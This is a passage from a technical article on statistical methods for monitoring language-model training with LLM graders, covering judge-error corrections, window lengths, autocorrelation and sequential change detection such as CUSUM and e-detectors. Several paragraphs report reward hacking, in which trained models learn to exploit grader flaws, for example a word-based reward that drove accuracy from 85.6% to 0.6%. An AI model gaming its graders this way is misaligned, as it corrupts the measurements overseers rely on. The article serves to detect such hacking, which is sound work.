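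In practice the team has to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of outputs, and that sample adds its own uncertainty. With n graded outputs, and a labelled sample containing m1 good outputs and m0 bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m0 + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m1]/J²

where p is the observed rate. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the standard error in the example is 3.2 points with 1,468 graded outputs and still 2.8 points with an unlimited number.

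Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but it would be a poor guide here because the interval is cut off at zero. The grader in the example passes 30% of outputs and has a specificity of 70%, which makes the estimated true rate zero. With the same grader and a true rate of 65%, their formula gives an interval about 17 points wide.

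Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It measures how far the grader's pass rate is from the human one on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the large sample. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on large sample − grader's rate on labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so it gives little weight to a poor grader's marks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the basic method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ is the most efficient approach for pass-or-fail marks.

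The table applies the formulas to the running example. It assumes unlimited grading and a separate random sample of labels at each checkpoint.

| Method | Standard error with 200 labels | Labels per checkpoint to detect 65% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.4 points | 1,468 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.8 points | 1,002 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points | 655 |
| PPI++ | 2.1 points | 596 |

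With 5,000 graded outputs per checkpoint instead of an unlimited number, basic prediction-powered inference would need 907 labels, so the grader reduces the human work but doesn't come close to eliminating it. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* shows that correction can at best halve the number of labels when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. The reduction is larger here because the grader is right about 90% of outputs while the model passes only 65%.

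With a weak grader, the Rogan-Gladen correction can give a worse estimate than human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to do better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

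The correction can also fail for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often items from two reviewers were similar, with a judge whose specificity was 91 out of 94. This judge mistakenly flags about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs, so any observed rate below 3.2% gives a negative estimate, which the paper replaces with zero. A team looking for a hack in 1% of outputs would face the same problem. To calculate its intervals, the paper resampled the data and the two error rates 10,000 times, which is a simple way to include the uncertainty from labelling.

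### When the error rates change

All these calculations assume that the labelled sample reflects the grader's errors on the outputs the team wants to measure. To save on labelling, a team may want to reuse labels from one checkpoint at later ones. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, even if the true pass rate changes. Prediction-powered inference does not allow it when the true pass rate changes. In the example, the grader's pass rate is 3.75 points too high at the earlier checkpoint and 5 points too high at the later one, so reusing the earlier adjustment would leave the later estimate 1.25 points too high.

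However, the grader's error rates may change as training changes the outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. As the models producing the answers got stronger, specificity fell substantially while sensitivity rose only slightly, because stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a drop in specificity from 68% to 17% in these experiments. The experiments compared different models, not checkpoints of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi treat it only as a hypothesis that graders with a reference answer behave the same way.

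A much smaller drop would hide the fall in the running example. If specificity went from 80% to about 71% as the true rate fell from 65% to 60%, the observed rate would stay at 68.75%. If specificity dropped to 60%, the observed rate would rise to 73%, and the correction based on old labels would give a true rate of 71% instead of 60%. More prompts would not fix this error and would make the team more confident that the true rate had risen.

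Reward hacking can cause this kind of shift. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, the grader passed every correct answer, so its specificity can be calculated from the published rates. It fell from about 44% before training to below 1% afterwards. J was then almost zero, and the pass rate gave practically no information about correctness.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from grader errors depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger them than on how common they are at first. In one experiment they describe, a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A team therefore cannot determine from a single measurement of J before training whether the pass rate will remain trustworthy.

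*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a correction across models can make a comparison much worse. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by a small J magnified the judge's bias. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

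A team could first test whether the error rates have changed, but that takes at least as many labels as measuring the true pass rate again. Detecting a drop in specificity from 80% to 71% requires 329 bad outputs at each checkpoint, and finding them requires labelling more than 800 outputs. With about 760 labels per checkpoint, basic prediction-powered inference would detect the five-point fall itself. Fiedler also found that a small, non-significant difference in J does not make it safe to share a correction between models. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction still produced a significant difference.

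For monitoring training, the best use of human labels is to label a fresh random sample at each important checkpoint and apply PPI++. Fiedler recommends reporting whether and how the rate is corrected, whether the models share a labelled sample, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J, each with its own interval. A comparison should also include the difference in J. Gupta and Joshi add that sensitivity and specificity should be measured on the trained model's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training.

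### Random noise and shared errors

Inconsistent marks from a language-model grader can lower J as well as ρ. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini flipped 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. If a pass-or-fail grader flipped 8% of its marks at random, J would be 0.84 and the running example would need 2,123 prompts per checkpoint. Taking the majority of three independent marks would raise J to 0.96 and reduce the requirement to 1,589. Real flips probably concentrate on borderline outputs, where a majority vote helps less.

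Repeated grading can't remove an error that the grader makes every time. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts with rule-based graders. Errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was about 0.69 for answers containing square roots and almost zero for answers with units. Differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of this correlation. By the design effect used earlier, 200 human labels spread over 25 such prompts would give about as much information as 42 independent ones, so a team should label one output from each of many prompts.

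Using several graders may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading graders provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

The grading procedure can introduce an error shared by a whole batch of outputs. To save money, a team might grade many outputs in one conversation, where earlier verdicts can influence later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this with 12 models and 63 items, including code to review and comments to moderate. Each model judged every item alone and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The earlier verdicts shifted the chance of a "no" by about five points on average, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes the shift as towards "no", but the paper's definition of its score and the word probabilities measured in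 two of the models suggest it was towards "yes".

The experiment produced 8,387 scores, each comparing ten repeated judgments with a baseline. Scores for the same item had a correlation of only 0.066, but there were about 133 per item, so Temkit estimates that all 8,387 carried about as much information as 870 independent scores. More scores would have made the estimate of the shift more precise but would not have reduced the shift itself.

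A five-point shift is as large as the fall in the running example. A team could see a change of that size between identical models if it graded one checkpoint's outputs separately and the next checkpoint's in a single conversation. A larger held-out set would only make the change look more certain. Temkit's remedy is to start a new conversation for every item.

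## How long the monitoring window should be

One training step rarely produces enough marks to detect a five-point fall in the pass rate, so teams usually average over several steps. The monitoring window, W, is the number of recent steps in the average. A longer window makes the average less noisy, but it includes more steps from before the model changed.

The examples below use the training step described earlier, with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. A held-out grader with constant error rates marks the rollouts, and every step uses different prompts. With a ρ of 0.4, the pass rate for one step has a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

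### Turning prompts into steps

The length of the window in steps is the required number of prompts divided by the number of prompts per step. With 8 rollouts per prompt, the running example needs 698 prompts at each checkpoint, which is 11 steps before the fall and 11 after it. The number of steps depends heavily on the batch size. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the example needs 643 prompts, which is 21 steps on each side with DeepSeek-AI's batches of 32 questions but only 2 with DAPO's batches of 512.

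If the pass rate was steady for a hundred steps or more before the fall, the team knows the baseline almost exactly, and nearly all the noise comes from the later window. Detecting an abrupt fall of d points with 80% power then takes

W = (2.80 × s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of one step. For a five-point fall this gives 5.3, so six steps are enough.

That assumes the window contains only steps from after the fall. In practice the team doesn't know when a fall will happen, so it averages the latest W steps each time. When t steps have passed since the fall and t is less than W, the average has dropped by only d × t/W. Six steps after a five-point fall, a 24-step window shows a drop of just 1.25 points. Dividing the drop by the standard error, s/√W, gives

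d × t/(s × √W)

The test has 80% power when this ratio reaches 2.80, so the delay grows with the square root of the window. A 24-step window takes 12 steps to reach 80% power, and a 100-step window takes 23. Windows shorter than six steps never reach 80%, because they are too noisy even when every step in them comes after the fall. A three-step window reaches at most 56%.

### The best window for a steady drift

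A drift calls for a longer window, because the most recent steps show the largest fall but there are few of them. Suppose the pass rate falls by b points per step from a known baseline. T steps after the decline began, the average over the last W steps reflects the rate at the middle of the window, so it has fallen by about b × (T − W/2). Divided by its standard error, the fall is

b × (T − W/2) × √W/s

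A longer window increases √W but reduces the term in brackets. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

T/(2√W) = 3√W/4, so W = 2T/3

The best window therefore covers the last two thirds of the time since the decline began. The pass rate fell so little in the first third that including those steps would shrink the average drop by a larger proportion than the noise.

With this window, the average has fallen by b × W and the ratio is b × W^(3/2)/s. Setting the ratio to 2.80 gives

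W = (2.80 × s/b)^(2/3) and T = 1.5 × W

If the true pass rate falls 0.1 point per step, the best window is about 24 steps. With that window, the test reaches 80% power about 35 steps after the decline begins, when the rate has fallen 3.5 points.

| Window | Steps to detect a sudden five-point fall | Steps to detect a drift of 0.1 point per step | Smallest lasting fall it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
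| 6 | 6 | 50 | 4.7 points |
| 12 | 8 | 39 | 3.3 points |
| 24 | 12 | 35 | 2.3 points |
| 48 | 16 | 40 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 23 | 48 | 1.1 points |

The best window depends on the speed of the drift, which the team won't know in advance, but the detection delay changes little near the optimum. Any window from 12 to 24 steps adds at most six steps to the shortest delay for the sudden fall and at most four for the drift. Much slower drifts need longer windows. At 0.01 point per step, the best window is about 110 steps and detection takes about 165, by which time the rate has fallen only 1.6 points.

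### When the baseline is uncertain

The 35-step figure depends on knowing the baseline. Without one, the team could fit a straight line to the steps since the decline began and test whether its slope differs from zero. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for how long this takes in environmental records such as ozone measurements. The formula has the same two-thirds power, but the line's starting level must be estimated from the same data as its slope, which delays detection in the example from 35 steps to about 54.

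Another option is to compare the latest window with the one just before it. This works best with windows of about 40 steps, and detection then takes about 46 steps. Short windows work badly because the pass rate in the earlier window soon starts falling too. With 12-step windows and a drift of 0.1 point per step, the difference never exceeds 1.2 points, so the power of each comparison stays near 11% however far the pass rate falls.

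The baseline is harder to estimate when the model is still improving, because the team has to compare the current pass rate with the one it expected. If the team fits a line to the 100 steps before the decline and extends it forward, any error in the slope makes the projection less accurate with each step. By the 35th step of the decline, the projection has a standard error of 1.1 points at the middle of the 24-step window, compared with 0.84 points for the window's average. This added error reduces the power to detect the decline from 80% to about 39%.

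Changing the grader version or sampling settings partway through a run causes a similar problem. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden shift in level, such as one caused by replacing an instrument, can lengthen the time needed to detect a trend by 50% or more. If the grader has changed, the team can have both versions mark the same rollouts and subtract the difference, instead of estimating the shift from the curve.

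### When successive steps share their errors

In training, the random error at one step may persist into the next, though so far we have treated the two as unrelated. *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 2001) gives the example of a population count, which one extra birth raises for as long as the animal lives. A model's weights can behave similarly, since the chance effects of one update remain until later updates undo them. Batches can also be related, for instance if the training data is sorted by subject or the system carries unused rollouts over to the next step.

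The autocorrelation, φ, is the correlation between the errors of successive steps. If it decays geometrically, errors two steps apart have a correlation of φ², errors three steps apart φ³, and so on. The variance of a W-step average is then

(s²/W) × [1 + 2 × sum of (1 − k/W) × φᵏ for k from 1 to W − 1]

Dividing W by the term in square brackets gives the effective number of steps. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on fluid-flow simulations, uses the same formula. For long windows, the bracketed term approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), a limit that also appears in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). When φ is 0.5, the limit is 3, so the variance triples.

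The time needed to detect a drift grows more slowly, by the cube root of this factor. With φ at 0.5, detection takes about 51 steps instead of 35.

| φ | Variance multiplied by, in long windows | Effective steps in a 24-step window | Best window for the drift | Steps to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 16 | 27 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.5 | 34 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 3.3 | 49 | 74 |
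| 0.9 | 19 | 2.0 | 63 | 95 |

An abrupt five-point fall takes 15 steps to detect instead of six when φ is 0.5.

Ignoring the autocorrelation makes the results look more precise than they are. In a 24-step window with a φ of 0.5, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms about 24% of the time. In Kirchner's simulations, which tested for a trend in 100 points, the false-alarm rate was roughly 30%. It was still about 15% when the significance level was tightened to 1%, and longer records made the problem worse.

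Skipping steps loses less information when the steps are autocorrelated. With a φ of 0.5, grading every third step in a 24-step window gives the precision of about 6.4 independent steps, compared with 8.5 for grading all of them. A team using an expensive grader would keep about three quarters of the information and pay a third as much for grading.

### Estimating φ from a training log

A pass rate that rises steadily is correlated with its own past even if the errors are independent. Suppose it rises by 0.1 point per step for 100 steps, with independent errors of 4.1 points. The correlation between each step's rate and the next is then about 0.33, and a team that took this for φ would double its estimate of the variance for no reason. As Kirchner points out, what matters is the correlation left over after removing the trend:

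1. Take the unsmoothed pass rate for each step and leave out the steep rise at the start of training.
2. Fit a straight line or a gentle curve to the rest, and subtract it.
3. Calculate the correlation between each remaining error and the next one.

The first step matters because the formula assumes that the errors behave the same way throughout. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection* likewise removes the start-up phase of a simulation before measuring autocorrelation. For the run described earlier, whose pass rate climbed from 7% to 41% in its first 50 steps, a team would estimate φ from the plateau that followed. Smoothed values don't work for this because neighbouring 24-step averages have a correlation of 0.96 even when the errors are independent.

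The fitted curve should not be too flexible either, because one that follows every bump will absorb the persistent errors the team is trying to measure, and the estimate of φ will be too low. Even with a straight line, the estimate tends to be low. For a series of 100 points, Kirchner puts the shortfall at about 0.05 when the estimate is below 0.5 and about 10% when it is higher.

Estimating φ well also takes a lot of data. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a few years of monthly data gave a good estimate of the noise level, but that a good estimate of φ took much longer. In one of their examples, estimating φ from two years of data gave a predicted detection time of 13.6 years, with a 95% interval from 9 to 20. In the drift example, if the team estimated φ from 100 steps, the same formula would give an interval of 41 to 64 steps around the 51-step detection time.

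The correlation between successive steps can mislead if correlations don't decay geometrically. When every step uses fresh prompts, the sampling errors are independent, and only the model's own fluctuations persist. If these fluctuations make up a quarter of the variance and have a φ of 0.9, successive steps have a correlation of only 0.225. Assuming geometric decay from that value would mean multiplying the variance by about 1.6, but the correct factor for a 24-step window is about 3.8 because the small correlation lasts for many steps. A team with a long log can check for this by removing the trend, averaging separate 24-step blocks, and measuring how much the averages vary.

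Kirchner advises explaining as much of the correlation as possible before treating it as noise. If the pass rate dips whenever a batch contains a lot of geometry, for example, the team can include the share of geometry prompts in the fitted curve. This reduces both s and φ, so it shortens the delay.

### Overlapping windows

Successive 24-step windows share 23 of their steps, so one unlucky batch can lower the monitored average for 24 steps. An average that stays below its threshold for ten steps in a row may therefore reflect a single bad batch rather than a real fall in the pass rate.

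If errors are independent, the averages of two overlapping W-step windows that end j steps apart have a correlation of 1 − j/W. When chance alone pushes a 24-step average below the threshold, the next average will also be below it about 73% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a window that doesn't overlap the first. Ten signals in a row from overlapping windows therefore give little more evidence of a real change than one signal does.

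Checking after every step raises the chance of at least one false alarm during the run, even though neighbouring checks tend to give similar results. To confirm a signal, the team can wait 24 steps, or longer if φ is high, for a window that shares no steps with the original one. Running the current checkpoint on several hundred new prompts is usually quicker.

### Fresh prompts or one fixed set

If every step uses the same 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, the random variation from step to step drops from 4.1 points to 1.6, because only the rollouts differ. Averaging 24 steps reduces it to about 0.3 points, but only as an estimate of the pass rate on those 64 prompts, not on the population.

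With a fixed prompt set and the paired correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the choice of prompts alone contributes a standard error of 2.7 points to the measured change, however long the window. With fresh prompts, a 24-step window covers 1,536 of them and the standard error is 0.84 points. The fixed set produces a smoother curve but a much less precise estimate of the change on prompts outside the set. A fixed set needs at least 147 prompts to detect a five-point fall in the population pass rate with 80% power, even with unlimited averaging.

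Larger fixed sets benefit more from averaging several checks. Suppose each check uses one rollout on each of 300 held-out prompts, and the baseline is a long average on the same prompts. One check can detect a fall of 7.1 points, an average of five checks can detect 4.4 points, and an average of unlimited checks can detect 3.5 points, so five checks provide most of the possible gain. But if the checks are 20 steps apart, the oldest of the five is 80 steps behind the newest, and the average will badly dilute a recent fall.

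Wang used this kind of averaging to compare the two software-repair training runs mentioned earlier. With one answer per question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96 threshold. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This is close to the formula's prediction of about 3.6, which comes from dividing the sampling variance by five, because nearly all the noise in this comparison came from sampling answers.

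Wang compared two runs over the same steps, which is easier than spotting a recent change within one run. If one run had begun to decline at the fifth checkpoint, the average would have hidden most of the decline. Wang also warns that enough averaging can make any consistent difference significant, even one between 60% and 61%, so a team needs to decide how large a change matters.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested averaging on a larger scale. Using existing models trained on 25 datasets, they checked how often the better of two small models predicted which dataset would produce the better large model. For the average score across 30 tests, averaging over several final checkpoints instead of using one raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. On the individual tests they list, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of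 1.6. Smoothing the scores during training also brought the rankings partway through closer to the final rankings at almost every step.

These results come from pretraining, where models learn to predict text, so the size of the gain may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The random variation is still relevant. Across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points.

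Heineman and colleagues use this variation between checkpoints as their measure of noise. That measure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is Wang's objection to curves from a fixed set. Heineman and colleagues object that purely statistical error bars can look small even when a test's scores change a lot from one checkpoint to the next. Both objections are sound, so a team monitoring a fixed set needs to measure the variation between steps from its log and add the variance from the choice of prompts.

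### Weighted averages

A flat average gives every step in the window the same weight and ignores everything older. An exponentially weighted average gives the newest step a weight of λ and shrinks the weight of each older step by a factor of 1 − λ:

new average = λ × latest pass rate + (1 − λ) × previous average

A λ of 1 uses only the latest step, while a value near 0 spreads small weights over nearly the whole run, as Montana State University explains in its course notes. With independent errors, the long-run variance is s² × λ/(2 − λ), a formula that Lucas and Saccucci also give. Setting this equal to s²/W shows which flat window has the same noise:

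λ = 2/(W + 1)

A 24-step window therefore corresponds to a λ of 0.08. SAS notes that the two kinds of average have similar properties and that, when matched this way, they have identical long-run limits for signalling a change. They differ in how quickly they respond.

| | Flat average, 24 steps | Exponential average, λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.84 points | 0.84 points |
| Steps to detect a sudden five-point fall | 12 | 8 |
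| Steps to detect a drift of 0.1 point per step | 35 | 35 |
| Weight of the latest step | 4% | 8% |
| Weight of steps more than 24 steps old | 0 | 14% |

The exponential average detects the sudden fall sooner because it gives more weight to recent steps. But one odd batch moves it twice as far as it moves the flat average, and old steps never drop out completely. Twenty-four steps after a five-point fall, the flat average has dropped by the full five points and the exponential average by 4.3.

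Weighting the steps differently would detect the drift only slightly sooner. The most powerful weighting makes each step's weight proportional to the time since the decline began. It reaches 80% power after 34 steps instead of 35, but the team could use it only if they knew when the decline began.

Training dashboards often apply exponential smoothing automatically. In an older guide from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the smoothing setting ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 − λ. A setting of 0.92 matches the 24-step window, and 0.99 matches a 199-step window. The software starts the average at zero and divides by a correction term so that early values aren't too low. Without the correction, a steady pass rate of 65% would appear as about 37% after ten steps at the 0.92 setting. The corrected curve is still noisier at first, with a standard error of 1.3 points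 after ten steps.

Weights & Biases now defaults to a time-weighted version of the same average. In similar code published by SwanLab, another tracking tool, the weights depend on the distance between points as a fraction of the horizontal axis's range, so the same setting averages over more steps as the run gets longer. That is convenient for reading a graph, but a test needs a fixed window, so the team should calculate its monitored average from the raw pass rates.

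### Windows that need future steps

SwanLab also offers a running average that uses points on both sides of each step. This centred average doesn't lag behind a steady trend, so it is useful for working out afterwards when something happened. During training, though, it can't give final values for the latest steps because the later points in their windows haven't been recorded yet.

Wang and colleagues used a centred window to date the start of reward hacking in the runs where they planted flaws in the grader. For each step, they averaged two measures over that step, the two before it and the two after it. The first measure was the gap between the scores with and without the planted bonus, and the second was the share of high-scoring answers that contained the shortcut. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both averages passed their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds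 would have been arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and took the most common starting step.

A team could calculate the same five-step averages during training, but each one would arrive two steps late. That delay is small compared with the effect of the thresholds. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, the estimated start of hacking ranged from step 91 to step 95 across the 12 pairs of thresholds. In the instruction-following run that rewarded a set format, the shortcut spread slowly, and the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

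Five steps may also be too few for a stable estimate. Wang and colleagues left out any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers. At that minimum, five steps give 100 answers. If those answers are independent, a measured share of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, almost as large as the 5-point spacing between their thresholds. A team using this rule for a live alarm would need more answers per step or a longer window, but lengthening a centred window would delay the alarm further.

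## Checking repeatedly without too many false alarms

A team usually checks its monitored average many times during a run, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes during the run, 30 independent checks at the 5% level have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

The chance of at least one false alarm changes when the checks share data. If the team tests a 24-step average after each of 30 successive steps, the chance is a little under 30%, because the averages overlap heavily. But a team that tests after every step will probably keep doing so, and over 720 steps, enough for 30 separate windows, the chance rises to over 99%.

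Repeated checking also causes false alarms in tests on language models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods designed for a single check made an error in 30% to 51% of runs, while a method designed for repeated checks erred in 1.6%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitored a language-model judge by repeatedly having it score answers that people had already rated. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams with no change on one dataset and 67% on another. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change on the first dataset, the alarm came before the change.

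### Run length and delay

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, judge a monitoring method by two averages. The average run length is the expected number of checks before a false alarm when nothing changes. The detection delay is the expected number of checks between a real change and the alarm. Independent checks at the 5% level have an average run length of 20 checks.

With an average run length of 600 checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% within 30 checks and about 63% within 600.

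To compare the remedies, suppose each check uses 300 fresh held-out prompts with one rollout each. The team knows the baseline pass rate is 65%, and the rate falls to 60% after check 15. The simulation uses the decimal digits of π as random numbers, converting two digits per check to a normal draw and rounding the result to a whole number of passes.

| Checks | Passes out of 300 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 15 (true rate 65%) | 186, 187, 207, 198, 192, 205, 202, 191, 193, 194, 190, 194, 193, 191, 202 |
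| 16 to 30 (true rate 60%) | 180, 175, 189, 173, 185, 184, 178, 193, 186, 169, 182, 173, 197, 180, 179 |

An ordinary 5% test signals a fall at 178 passes or fewer, so it raises the alarm at check 17. The test does detect the fall quickly, but it avoided false alarms before the fall partly by luck, because the chance of getting through 15 unchanged checks without one is only 46%.

### A stricter threshold

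The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of planned checks. With 30 checks, each has a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.14. To keep 80% power at a single check, the team has to multiply its sample by

(3.14 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.02

The running example then needs about 2,970 prompts per checkpoint instead of 1,468 if each checkpoint uses different prompts, or about 2,080 instead of 1,028 if the checkpoints share prompts. The correction works however the checks are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap.

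With only 300 prompts per check, the stricter test signals a fall at 169 passes or fewer. It misses the two low results at checks 17 and 19 and raises the alarm at check 25, where the count is exactly 169. The p-chart, the traditional factory chart for proportions, works similarly, with limits three standard errors above and below the baseline. Both methods use only the current check's result, so several moderately low results in a row don't trigger an alarm.

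### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive checks. The team chooses the baseline and the changed rate it wants to detect, here 65% and 60%. Each output then gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability under the changed rate divided by its probability under the baseline. A failure adds ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.134, and a pass subtracts ln(0.65/0.60) = 0.080. The update rule is

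score = 0.134 × failures − 0.080 × passes

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

The chart signals when the sum reaches a threshold, h. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long period of good results from hiding a later fall.

With a threshold of 5.4, a chart for falls raises a false alarm about once every 1,200 checks on average, or about once every 600 if the team also runs a matching chart for rises. On the simulated stream, the sum never exceeds 0.5 before the fall and is back at zero by check 15. It then goes to 1.6, 4.3, 4.0 and 7.1 over the next four checks, so the chart raises the alarm at check 19, six checks before the stricter single-check test does.

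Raising h by 1 multiplies the run length by about 2.8 and delays detection of this fall by about 0.6 checks. When no good approximation is available, the team can choose h by simulation. *CGR-CUSUM*, for example, sets the limits of a hospital chart so that the simulated chance of a false alarm over six years is 5%.

The failure rate a chart is tuned to detect affects which changes it detects quickly. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, compared two charts for a process with a 1% failure rate and slightly correlated outputs. The chart tuned to detect 2.5% took 2,351 items on average to detect a rise to 1.5%, compared with 3,155 for the chart tuned to 4%. The chart tuned to 4% was slightly faster at detecting a rise to 10%.

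The chart can also allow for prompt difficulty. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, the score for each surgical patient depends on the predicted chance of death. The same formula applied to prompts would give a failure on a prompt that normally fails 5% of the time about five times the weight of a failure on one that normally fails 80% of the time. This would help when the mix of prompts changes between checks, provided the predicted failure rates are accurate.

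Researchers have begun using these charts within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the moment a model starts inventing facts as the change to detect. A CUSUM that assumed the wrong probability distribution took 41 tokens to react, far more than the theoretical minimum. Pass-or-fail marks avoid this problem because the chance of a pass fully determines their distribution.

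### Methods that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid methods keep their guarantee even if the team looks after every observation and decides when to stop from what it sees. Many of them use an e-process, which works like a bettor's wealth in a game that is fair, or unfavourable, when nothing has changed. The wealth starts at 1. For a fall from 65% to 60%, each pass multiplies it by 0.60/0.65 = 0.923 and each failure by 0.40/0.35 = 1.143. At a true rate of 65%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

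0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 1.143 = 1

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A team could therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often it checks.

But one e-process started at the beginning is poor at detecting a late change. On the simulated stream, the wealth shrinks to about one 22-billionth by check 15, and it is still below 1 at check 30. An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet at every check. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up the wealth from all the bets:

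new total = (old total + 1) × the check's multiplier

Each check's multiplier is the product of its 300 individual multipliers. The total is 0.08 after check 15, then 5.4, 94, 70 and 1,594 after the next four checks.

Shin and colleagues prove that a detector that raises the alarm when its total reaches A will run for an average of at least A checks before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for a detector of this type, the chance of a false alarm in the first m checks is at most m/A. A threshold of 1,200 therefore allows at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over 30 checks, which leaves another 2.5% for detecting rises. The detector raises the alarm at check 19.

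| Method, testing for falls and rises | Average checks to a false alarm | Average checks to detect the fall | Alarm on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 20 | 2.3 | Check 17 |
| Stricter threshold for 30 checks | 600 | About 10 | Check 25 |
| CUSUM with h = 5.4 | About 600 | About 4 | Check 19 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold 1,200 | At least 600 | 5 or fewer | Check 19 |

The CUSUM threshold in the table comes from an approximation. With the proven threshold, ln(1,200) = 7.1, the CUSUM would signal about one check later on average. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the team uses the proven threshold, because it never signals later than the CUSUM at the same threshold.

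A confidence sequence gives an interval at every check, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. With s for the standard deviation of one check's pass rate, one version for the average of the first t checks has a half-width of

(s/t) × √[(t + 1) × ln((t + 1)/0.05²)]

After 15 checks, the confidence sequence has a margin of ±2.2 points, compared with ±1.4 for an ordinary interval. On the simulated stream, it first excludes 65% at check 25, when it runs from 61.5% to 64.9%. It takes this long because the average still includes the 15 checks from before the pass rate fell. Confidence sequences are better suited to a fixed question, such as whether one finished model beats another, and can save work by letting the team stop early. *Rank Confidence Sequences* determined which of 395 models were in the top three using 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most of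 the models were far from the top-three boundary.

A team can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring runs. Teams usually do this by giving later bets smaller starting stakes, so later changes take longer to detect. With one common choice of stakes, detecting the running example's fall at check 100 could take almost six extra checks. A training run has a planned end, so limiting the chance of a false alarm over the planned number of checks is usually the better choice.

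### What continuous validity costs

Kotawala estimated the penalty for repeated checking in the leaderboard comparisons described earlier. Like the McNemar test, the e-process uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. It averages 98 bets on different departures from an even split between the models and signals a difference when the average reaches 20.

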